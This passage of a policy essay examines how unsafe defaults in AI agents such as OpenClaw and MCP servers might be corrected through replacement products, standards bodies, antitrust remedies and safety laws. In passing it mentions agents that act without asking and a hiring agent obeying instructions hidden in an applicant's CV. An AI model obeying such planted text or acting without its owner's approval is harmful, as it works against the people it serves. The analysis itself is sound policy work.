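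IMDA wrote that accepting these risks should be a deliberate decision, not the result of overlooked defaults. But the case study lists 27 practices, and some need skills that most owners of a personal agent don't have. A company with a security team can follow much of the list, but an individual without those skills is likely to keep most of the defaults.

### Did anyone leave OpenClaw?

The evidence on OpenClaw's use late in 2026 is thin. Amplifying's *OpenClaw* ranks it 38th among 44 AI agents, but that index relies partly on code that agents publish on GitHub, and it had detected none from OpenClaw. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of how much people use OpenClaw, which they mainly use for messages and errands. The scans don't show its total use either, because an agent that runs safely on a laptop never appears in them. The project is still active, and a nonprofit foundation now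 runs it while developers continue to release new versions.

Meta's Muse, with ten million accounts, has probably reached more people than OpenClaw ever did. OpenAI, which hired Steinberger in February, now sells an agent too. These hosted agents remove one danger, because the owner has no gateway to leave open, but they don't necessarily ask before they act, as OpenAI's Dots show. If they are displacing OpenClaw, easy setup and the companies' existing audiences are likelier reasons than safety. Many of their users had probably never installed OpenClaw.

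### What made replacement easier

| | Model files | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| What was unsafe | Opening a file could run hidden code | Many open gateways, and commands without approval |
| Who offered something safer | Hugging Face, then PyTorch | NanoClaw, Nvidia and the project itself |
| What moving cost the user | Often only a software update | A new setup, more limits or more interruptions |
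| Who could change the default widely | Hugging Face and PyTorch | The project, for new users and those who update |
| How use shifted | 41% of files in about two years | Unknown |

Safetensors was close to a drop-in substitute. A developer could load the same model with the same command, without waiting for colleagues to switch. The format removed the ability to run code, but hardly anybody wanted model files to do that. NemoClaw is closer to a drop-in substitute than NanoClaw is, because it keeps OpenClaw itself. But no safer agent can be a perfect substitute for one with unlimited access, because that access is a large part of what people like about it.

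Hugging Face could also change the default. OpenClaw's developers had similar power over new installations, and they used it both to require logins and to remove approvals. The power to change a default for everyone therefore helps only if whoever holds it wants the safer setting. Hugging Face had good reason to want it, because a website full of dangerous files would have put off its users, whereas OpenClaw's developers had to weigh safety against a feature that was attracting people.

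Speed gave model developers a reason to switch besides safety. Faster connections and better search rankings similarly helped HTTPS. The safer agents, however, mostly do less or interrupt their users more, in return for protection from an attack that may never come. Automatic review could reduce that disadvantage, and so could a hosted agent that is both safer and easier to set up.

PyTorch's change in 2025 is an exception. The maintainers made restricted loading the default even though it made nothing faster and stopped some files from working. A safer option can therefore become the default without offering any other benefit, if the people in charge are willing to put up with complaints. But the maintainers waited more than two years after introducing the option, and by then Hugging Face's work had probably reduced the number of people the change would affect.

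Two cases aren't enough to show how much each of these conditions matters. Safetensors met all three, so its success doesn't show whether two would have been enough. The cases also differ in too many other ways. Safetensors has had four years to spread and OpenClaw's rivals less than one, and a file format is much simpler than an agent that people trust with their mail. Safer formats that nobody adopted would be a useful comparison, but they are hard to find because nobody adopted them.

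A better test would be for OpenClaw to make automatic review the default for new users. If they kept it on and the project continued to grow, that would suggest the current default persists mainly because nobody has changed it. If many of them switched it off or moved to an agent with weaker safeguards, the obstacle would be user preference, which would also hinder a safer rival.

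## Can standards bodies still act once a product has spread?

Hugging Face and PyTorch could replace an unsafe default because they maintained the software that contained it. A standards body doesn't maintain the software, and it usually starts work after a product has spread. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) argues that a technology is easy to change early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, changing it is slow and expensive.

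For many unsafe defaults in AI, only the second half of this dilemma holds. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, one of which concerns knowledge. The danger of an open server was already known when MCP appeared, so ignorance can't explain why MCP lacked authentication rules early on. The dilemma fits an agent's starting permissions better, because nobody could know in 2024 what people would let agents do, or how quickly they would tire of approving commands.

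Collingridge recommended making mistakes easy to correct instead of relying on better predictions. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain that he favoured keeping several technical options open and choosing those with a low "control cost", the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. Where that cost is unknown, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if they fail. He also wanted scrutiny to continue after a technology became entrenched.

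Suppose a login system costs $1 million to include in a protocol at launch, or $8 million to add once thousands of companies have built on it. Including it at launch is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above one in eight. If the designers leave room for it, so that adding it later costs only $2 million, waiting is cheaper on average unless that chance is above one in two. A design that is easier to change later therefore makes it less important to guess right at the start. This calculation ignores any harm done before the login system is added, which favours acting early.

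Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or give them real influence.

### Three ways to act late

A standards body can adopt the dominant design and improve it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, took over SSL, the Netscape encryption protocol that made HTTPS possible, and published an improved version, TLS, in January 1999. This approach works only if the design's owner gives up control, large companies adopt the new version, and somebody retires the old one. The IETF did not ban the last version of SSL until June 2015, after a serious attack had led Google and Mozilla to switch it off in their browsers.

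Standards bodies have a harder time when they write a rival to a product that has already spread. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) developed the OSI network protocols, and from August 1990 the US government required its agencies to ask for OSI when they bought new networks. But the internet's own protocols already worked and came free with many computers, while OSI products were late and expensive. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. A rival needs to arrive before the leader is widely used, or to offer each adopter a benefit that doesn't depend on everyone else switching.

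The remaining option is to set requirements that any product must meet. For example, a standards body could require a login for every request to a server that can change a user's data. That rule would cover MCP and whatever replaces it, and nobody would have to leave MCP to comply. Outsiders can check compliance by running the kind of scans that Padilla and Zhou's team ran. But the rule has no effect unless a buyer, an insurer or a government rejects products that fail.

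### Who pays for the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP in December 2025, is an attempt at the first approach. It is an industry group, not a recognised standards body, so MCP remains a de facto standard. The foundation's eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 it had 305 members in all.

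At the Agentic AI Foundation's list prices, a Platinum member pays at least $350,000 in dues and gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay at least $200,000 each and elect someone to a shared seat. Together, the 18 founding Gold members would have paid $3.6 million, compared with $2.8 million from the Platinum members, and had far less say. Approved charities, universities and government bodies can join free but can't vote. The board shows the gap in Collingridge's advice, because it has no representative for people harmed by someone else's agent.

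The board mainly controls money and admissions. When Anthropic handed over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the project announced that it would keep its existing maintainers and full control of its technical direction.

The Agentic AI Foundation's decisions about which projects to admit could still matter a good deal to a safer rival. A new project needs votes from more than half of the foundation's technical committee before it goes to the board. The committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members, so a protocol that competed with MCP would need five votes. Until recently, it would also have needed to be widely used already, because even the lower of the foundation's two entry levels required successful use "in production at a wide scale" (Surtani, 2026). In September 2026, the foundation announced a new level for promising projects that few people use yet.

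### Can a security change pass over a large member's objection?

Anyone can propose a change to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a group of eight core maintainers decides whether to accept it. According to the protocol's governance rules, the maintainers take part as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Two of the eight are lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the other six.

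A security proposal can therefore pass even if Google, Microsoft or OpenAI objects. It is very unlikely to pass against the wishes of the two lead maintainers, who both work at Anthropic. The other six can't abolish the veto on their own, because only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules.

This gives two Anthropic employees the final say, which is slightly different from giving it to Anthropic. The rules expect lead maintainers to explain their reasoning in public. One of them, Den Delimarsky, has done much to tighten MCP's security. The Model Context Protocol announcement of his promotion in April 2026 credits him with co-writing the authorization rules, and he proposed the rule that applications must show users the command that starts a local server. But neither employee seems likely to impose a change that Anthropic strongly opposed. The foundation already hosted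 MCP when OX Security reported its concerns about the local server command in January 2026, but Anthropic still provided the response.

Large members can ignore a rule they dislike, which gives them more power than a vote does. If the maintainers made authentication compulsory and ChatGPT kept connecting to open servers, the owners of those servers would have little reason to add a login. Demand from large customers can instead lead to stronger controls. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an addition that lets a company's IT department decide centrally which servers its employees can reach. Organisations had told the project that they couldn't adopt MCP without such control.

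### What the foundation tests

In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation launched its first certification. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* describes a two-hour multiple-choice exam on how MCP works, with 24% of it on security and governance. Someone who passes should know why an open server is dangerous, but the certificate isn't evidence that the servers they build are safe.

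Separate conformance tests are meant to ensure that different software kits implement the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification in compatible ways (Carleton, 2026). Since the July 2026 revision, a technical change to MCP cannot become final without such a test. The project also grades the kits, and MCP's rules require maintainers of top-grade kits to deal with security problems within seven days.

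These tests can only be as strict as the specification, which doesn't require a login. The foundation could fix this without changing MCP by adding a second grade for servers that require a login and limit what each user can do. Applications could then show users a server's grade before they connect.

### How far official work has got

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its main effort on agents in February 2026, 15 months after the release of MCP. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity. NIST also plans security evaluations to help consumers compare products. These could help buyers, who otherwise can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. NIST first requested comments, due in March and April. One of the papers it put out for comment treats MCP as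 a standard to build on.

European bodies started earlier and have had more trouble. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month the two organisations shortened their procedures and set a new target of late 2026. Meanwhile, lawmakers have postponed the duties.

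| Work | Start | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Release, November 2024 | 97 million monthly downloads, December 2025 | 13 months |
| Standards for the EU's AI Act | Commission's request, May 2023 | Target for the main standards, late 2026 | About 3½ years |
| ETSI's standard on AI security | British code of practice, January 2025 | European standard, January 2026 | 12 months |
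| The IETF's OAuth 2.1 | First draft, March 2020 | Still a draft when MCP adopted it, March 2025 | 5 years |

Even if the AI Act standards had been ready on time, they would have done little about MCP. They cover systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit and medical care, so they usually wouldn't apply to an agent that answers its owner's email.

The third row shows that a formal body can move quickly when others have done the groundwork. ETSI, a European body that began in telecommunications, turned a British government code into a technical specification in three months and a full European standard in a year. Under the standard, which is voluntary, developers and operators should control access to their models, data and interfaces, among other things.

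ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, came out in December 2023, before MCP. A company could be certified under it and still accidentally publish a server without a login. ISO/IEC 27090, a more specific guide to security threats against AI systems, was still a draft in 2025.

The IETF has probably influenced MCP's security more than any of these other bodies, though it has no finished standard for agents. In February 2020 it published a way to mark an access token with the service it is meant for, and MCP's maintainers based their June 2025 token rule on it. Their 2026 rule on checking which login service sent a reply uses an IETF standard from 2022. General-purpose security methods can be ready years before the product that needs them, and the maintainers of a fast-growing protocol can adopt them in months.

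### Too slow to matter?

Plenty of evidence supports the pessimistic view that formal bodies act late and then approve whatever already dominates. Adobe released the PDF format in 1993, and ISO made it an official standard in 2008, when it had been the normal way to exchange finished documents for years. The Agentic AI Foundation's old entry rule had a similar effect because it excluded protocols that had not yet spread.

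A product's early spread may be a small part of its eventual use. The Linux Foundation reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August were 98 times their January level. A security requirement that took effect in January 2026 would have looked more than a year late, yet would have come before nearly all of the current use through ChatGPT. MCP servers also come and go quickly, so a rule for new ones would soon cover a large share of the total. Lateness is a bigger problem for a rival protocol, because people would have to abandon what they have built to switch to it.

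The optimistic view is that voluntary standards gain force later, when buyers, insurers or lawmakers start to insist on them. For example, the card industry's security council made merchants stop using SSL and the first version of TLS by June 2018, while the IETF did not formally retire that version of TLS until March 2021. The council could act first because merchants who ignored its rules risked penalties under their contracts.

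Something similar may be starting for agents. AIUC-1, a private standard from a company that also works with insurers, certifies individual agent products. It added checks on MCP security in early 2026, and the software company UiPath obtained a certificate that March. Insurers also need evidence of what went wrong. Decipher's *Linux Foundation Backs New TRACE AI Security Standard* (2026) describes TRACE, a standard for tamper-evident records of which model ran, in what environment and under what rules. Its developers, including Intel and Microsoft, built it from six existing standards. In Burnat and Davidson's model, better evidence of this kind would push a vendor to reduce harm even if its customers could not leave. Neither scheme has much of a track record yet, and vendors may choose the certificate that is easiest to get, as they did under the Common Criteria.

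The failure of OSI shows that government purchasing power has limits. The US government was asking its agencies to give up a network that worked. Buyers can comply much more easily with a requirement that lets them keep the dominant product, and such a requirement would be enough to fix most unsafe defaults.

The closest precedent for AI is the shared default password. Many cameras and other connected devices came with the same password on every unit, which let attackers take over large numbers of them. In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code whose first rule was against such passwords. ETSI turned the code into a specification within months and a European standard in June 2020, and a British law banning these passwords took effect in April 2024. ETSI's standard on AI security also began as a British code, published in January 2025. If that code took as long to become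 law, the law would take effect in mid-2030.

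## Can regulators change a default after a product has won?

A safety rule can work even if nobody switches products. Britain's law against shared default passwords, for example, applies to every new camera in the shops, so buyers don't have to look for a safer brand. Regulators can also work indirectly by making it easier to leave the leading product, as competition authorities do with choice screens, limits on exclusive deals and orders to open a platform to rivals. These measures improve safety only if people move to a safer product or the leading company improves its own to keep them.

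### Microsoft's browser choice screen

Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* traces the best-known choice screen to a 2007 complaint from the browser maker Opera, which objected to Microsoft building Internet Explorer into Windows. In December 2009 Microsoft agreed to offer European users a choice of browsers, and the screen appeared in March 2010. Internet Explorer then lost users in Europe, but it also lost them in countries without the screen, mostly to Google's Chrome.

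A mistake by Microsoft gives a slightly better test. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013), the company left the browser choice screen out of an update to Windows 7 from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads as a result. That seems too high, because at least 40% of those users would have had to pick Firefox, well above its share of the European market. But Mozilla's downloads from the screen rose sharply once Microsoft restored it, so some people were using it.

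The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each user who was not shown the screen. The Commission had relied on Microsoft to report on its own compliance, which helps explain how the screen could be missing for 14 months.

### Paying people to try Bing

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment that separates the reasons people stay with a market leader. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google. A browser extension recorded participants' searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it.

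One group had to choose a default search engine and got detailed help with setting it, but only 1.2% of its Google users chose Bing. If the trouble of changing a setting had been keeping people on Google, we would expect far more of them to have switched.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of those kept Bing afterwards. About 19% of those offered the money therefore ended up choosing Bing, 16 times the share among those who only had to choose. Two-thirds of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

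A third group received $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Of the 81% who accepted, 46% were still on Bing two months later. Among those who stayed, 38% had come to prefer it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate how several policies would affect Bing's share of US desktop searches, which was 11% in their model.

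| Policy | Change in Bing's share (percentage points) | Effect on users, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 | Small gain |
| Bing as the default in every browser | +39 | Loss of $73 |
| Bing as the default, with a choice screen later | +15 | Almost none |
| No inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs | +13 | Gain of $6 |

A choice screen does little because most people choose the product they already know. It works better to make an alternative the default first and show the screen later, because everyone has then tried the alternative. A regulator could do this with AI by requiring new phones to start with a less familiar assistant and ask the owner to choose after a month. That would be riskier with an agent than with a search engine, since the owner might have to give two companies access to the same mailbox.

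The researchers also estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive and would keep almost any default. These users are hard to persuade to switch, but changing the default would protect them even if they never open a settings menu. The $73 loss is a reason for caution, because it comes from giving everyone a default that many people strongly dislike, and constant approval requests could be unpopular in the same way.

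In another part of the experiment, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary search results on every page for some people who were trying Bing. These users rated the results less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only about 3 percentage points, and the researchers could not rule out no effect or a fall of 9 points. If people mostly put up with search results in the wrong order, they are unlikely to leave an AI agent over a permission they have never noticed.

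Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs in search were negligible, but their participants were better educated than average and all used desktop computers, where changing a search engine takes a minute. Switching costs wouldn't be negligible for a company replacing an AI agent that runs its payroll.

### What US courts have ordered for Gemini

In August 2024 a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. By the time the court considered remedies, chatbots had become a possible threat to search engines. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the judge included chatbots in the remedies to stop Google from using its dominance in search to win the chatbot market too.

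The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from making phone makers install Gemini to get the Google Play app store, and from paying them to keep rival assistants off their devices. Google may still pay for Gemini to be the default, but each agreement has to end within a year. A safer assistant therefore has a chance each year to replace Gemini on a company's phones, if its maker can match Google's offer.

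The judge refused to order choice screens, the sale of Chrome or a complete ban on payments for default placement. Based on the search experiment, the lack of a choice screen will make little difference, but allowing payments may matter a great deal.

Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies such as OpenAI. These competitors must meet data security standards and renew their certification every year. Allcott and colleagues doubt that such sharing has much effect. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that lead to a click only from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they call this part of their analysis speculative.

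Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, describes the remedies against Google as a six-year framework. Both sides have appealed. The US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides wanted a hearing as soon as 9 December. The states in the case want the appeals court to ban Google from paying to be the default, which the judge refused to do. They argue that without a ban, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

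### Android and WhatsApp in Europe

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, among other things, to let rivals work with their systems. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out an order of 16 July 2026 under this law. The order covers 11 Android features that AI assistants need, such as waking up at a spoken phrase, reading what is on the screen and operating other apps in the background. Google has reserved many of these for Gemini. It must give rivals equally effective access, free of charge, by 1 August 2027, with an extra year to let a phone listen for several assistants at once.

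The order will help a careful newcomer compete, but it will also let more companies' agents act inside people's apps. The Commission therefore allows Google to restrict five of the most sensitive features to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google must publish the final conditions by 1 May 2027, and each application must be assessed within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this arrangement for putting Google in charge of certifying its own competitors, directly or through bodies it approves. One possible condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which nobody can measure the way they can test a software interface. Google can also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. Google could use these powers to keep out unsafe agents, but also to delay a safer one that threatened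 Gemini.

*The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, warned before the order that opening Android could weaken security. It proposed giving deep access only to products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That would not satisfy all of Google's objections, but rivals would have to meet a public standard instead of one written by their main competitor.

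Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September against the Android order and a companion order on search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that the company cites risks to privacy and security. An appeal does not by itself suspend an order, so the 2027 deadline still applies.

In the WhatsApp case, the Commission acted before finishing its investigation. Meta had changed its terms to keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and later offered to let them back for a fee. Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, reports that the Commission considered the fee too high for competitors to survive. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta said it would appeal, and objected that the order would let some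 of the world's largest companies use a paid service for free.

The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, justified acting quickly by saying that "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, The Irish Times, 2026). The Commission published its full reasoning in October. It rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified shutting rivals out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

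Britain has similar powers under a 2024 law. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for the company. The decision covered AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant, which the regulator said it would keep under review. In January 2026 it proposed making choice screens for search engines a legal requirement.

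None of these American, European or British measures covers whether Gemini or Meta's assistant should ask the user before acting, so they could spread a safer default only by helping a company that offers one.

### Rules that change the product itself

Safety and technical rules have a shorter route to the default, although they can still take years to arrive.

| Rule | How entrenched the old practice was | First official step | Date the duty applies | Evidence of effect |
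|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK ban on shared default passwords | Common, but little depended on it | October 2018 | April 2024 | Thin |
| EU common charger | Apple's own connector had many matching accessories | June 2009 | December 2024 | iPhones changed in September 2023 |
| EU requirement for secure default settings | Varies widely between products | September 2022 | December 2027 | None yet |

Shared passwords did a lot of harm, though they were easy to fix. In 2016 malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, mainly by trying about 60 common combinations of user name and password. The British law requires each device to have its own password or let the owner set one. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

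Manufacturers could comply without breaking compatibility, since no app or accessory needed every camera to have the same password. But the law does nothing about cameras that people already own. If a camera lasts eight years, about three-quarters of those in use when the law took effect would still be running two years later. These older cameras also make the law's effect hard to measure, because attackers can keep finding them long after new ones have improved.

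The common charger rule is a good test of whether law can change an entrenched product, though the rule is mainly about waste and convenience. In 2009, when phones used more than 30 types of charger, Apple and other manufacturers voluntarily agreed to support the micro-USB connector. Most of them adopted it, but Apple complied by offering an adapter, and in 2012 it introduced another connector of its own, Lightning.

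In 2022 the EU made a newer connector, USB-C, compulsory for phones sold from 28 December 2024. Apple had argued that such a rule would hold back innovation, but it switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide 15 months before the deadline. Apple already used USB-C on laptops and some iPads, so it might have changed the iPhone eventually, but the law brought about the change in less than a year, after 13 years of voluntary agreement had failed to do so.

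The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general law on unsafe defaults. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU and requires them to come with a "secure by default configuration", though a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different settings for a custom-made product. The Act also requires suitable protection against unauthorised access and, where appropriate, automatic security updates that are on unless the user turns them off. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

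The Act would normally cover an AI agent that a company sells for people to install. The company would find it hard to defend an agent that accepted outside connections without a login. The law is less clear about agents that run commands without approval. OpenClaw calls this default intentional, and a company selling a similar agent could argue that its customers want the convenience and that a sandbox makes it safe enough. Whether that argument succeeds will depend on the company's risk assessment and on technical standards that European bodies are still writing.

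The Act also has gaps that matter for AI. A nonprofit foundation that maintains open-source software has lighter duties and doesn't face the Act's fines. The Act mostly doesn't cover online services that aren't part of a product, a category that probably includes many remote MCP servers. Regulators can still reach MCP through the companies that sell products built with its software kits, since those companies are responsible for the security of the whole product. Software on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the design rules unless its maker changes it substantially, and a pure security fix usually doesn't count.

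### What the EU's AI Act can require

The AI Act sets its strictest product requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI that selects job applicants or judges whether someone should get a loan. The provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The system must also keep records and resist manipulation by outsiders. These duties could bar a widely used hiring agent from sending rejections that no one can review or obeying instructions hidden in an applicant's CV.

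The duties depend on what the provider intends a system to be used for, so a general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it has a billion users. A company that turns a general assistant into a hiring tool can become subject to the provider's duties, even though it may have little control over defaults built into the original product.

High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. The delay means more systems may escape the duties altogether, because most systems already on the market when the rules begin must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent launched in 2027 could therefore keep a default that would be prohibited in a competitor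 launched in 2028.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. These duties could affect how a model behaves in every product that uses it, but they barely cover what an agent platform lets the model do with someone's mailbox.

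The Act sets one default for chatbots of every size. Since August 2026, a chatbot has had to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

### How far US law reaches

The United States has no equivalent general law on AI products. The FTC can act against unfair business practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If most users don't know a setting exists, a vendor would have a weak defence in arguing that they could avoid a bad default by changing it.

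In 2022 the FTC used this power against a default in *Fortnite*, a video game with hundreds of millions of players. It objected that the game left voice and text chat on for children and teenagers, exposing them to bullying and harassment by strangers. The game's maker, Epic, agreed to keep chat off for them unless a parent or the teenager turned it on. Epic could make the change centrally, and players could keep the game. But the FTC acted five years after *Fortnite* came out, and the agreement bound only Epic.

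Some industries have a regulator that can act faster. In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because its driver-assistance software could let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla turned the feature off by remote update after meetings with the road safety regulator, which can order a recall if a carmaker refuses to make one. No federal agency has had comparable authority over an AI agent that sends email or pays bills.

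States have been more willing to write defaults into law. California banned shared default passwords on connected devices from January 2020, four years before Britain. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbot operators to send break reminders by default, at least every three hours, to users they know are minors. Its law on the most powerful AI models, which took effect the same month, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't set product defaults.

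A state's rule can spread across the country if making a separate version for that state would cost more than changing the product everywhere. But the rule may not survive federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has considered overriding some of them.

### Could the cure be worse?

One objection is that the law may lock in the wrong standard. If the EU had made micro-USB compulsory in 2009, it would have needed to change the law before phones could switch to USB-C, which appeared five years later. AI changes faster than chargers. A law that had copied MCP's login rules of March 2025 would have endorsed automatic registration, but in July 2026 the protocol's maintainers told developers to stop adding it.

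Lawmakers can reduce this risk by specifying an outcome instead of a design. The British password law doesn't specify how manufacturers should create unique passwords. A login requirement for MCP servers could similarly leave the method to developers. The charger law names a design, but it lets the Commission update the technical standard without a new law.

Rules that require an outcome without prescribing a method can be harder to enforce, as the dispute over Android shows. The Commission does not prescribe how Google must open Android's features, so Google can adapt as the technology changes. Wolters Kluwer argues that this makes compliance harder to check than if Google had to provide a particular interface. The best outcome rules avoid most of this problem because outsiders can test compliance. For example, anyone can check a ban on shared default passwords by buying two cameras and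 comparing their passwords. A rule that an agent must be "adequately hardened" would be harder to enforce because no simple test can establish that it is.

Even a testable rule can produce the wrong behaviour. If a law measured compliance by the number of approval requests, a vendor could comply by showing so many that people stopped reading them. European websites already show so many cookie notices that people click through them without reading.

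Another objection is that compliance costs favour the incumbent. If every company must spend $5 million to meet a rule, a company with a billion users spends half a cent per user, and one with 100,000 users spends $50 per user. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used, and Google gained market share over smaller suppliers. A safety rule could similarly drive out small companies whose products were already safe.

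The cost of changing a default, and who bears most of it, depends on the rule. Giving each camera its own password costs very little. For some defaults, the incumbent may spend more than a newcomer, because it has to repair a product that thousands of other companies build on, while the newcomer can design its product to comply from the start. California's law on powerful models spares small companies by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a revenue threshold would have missed OpenClaw, which spread widely while it was still a hobby project. Regulators would do better to exempt small companies from paperwork and audits but apply the most basic safety requirements to everyone.

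The objection to competition measures, that people who can switch easily may still choose a less safe product, is harder to answer. Data portability makes it easier to switch, but the next assistant may be more careful or less. Since 2018, EU law has given people the right to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and to have it sent directly to another company where technically feasible. This right probably covers someone's conversations with an assistant, but not necessarily what the assistant has inferred about them.

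Regulators can set a minimum level of safety before they make switching easier. The conditions for Android's sensitive features are an early attempt at this, though they would be more convincing if someone other than Google wrote them. If every assistant had to ask before sending money to someone new, people could choose the cheapest or fastest one without losing that protection.
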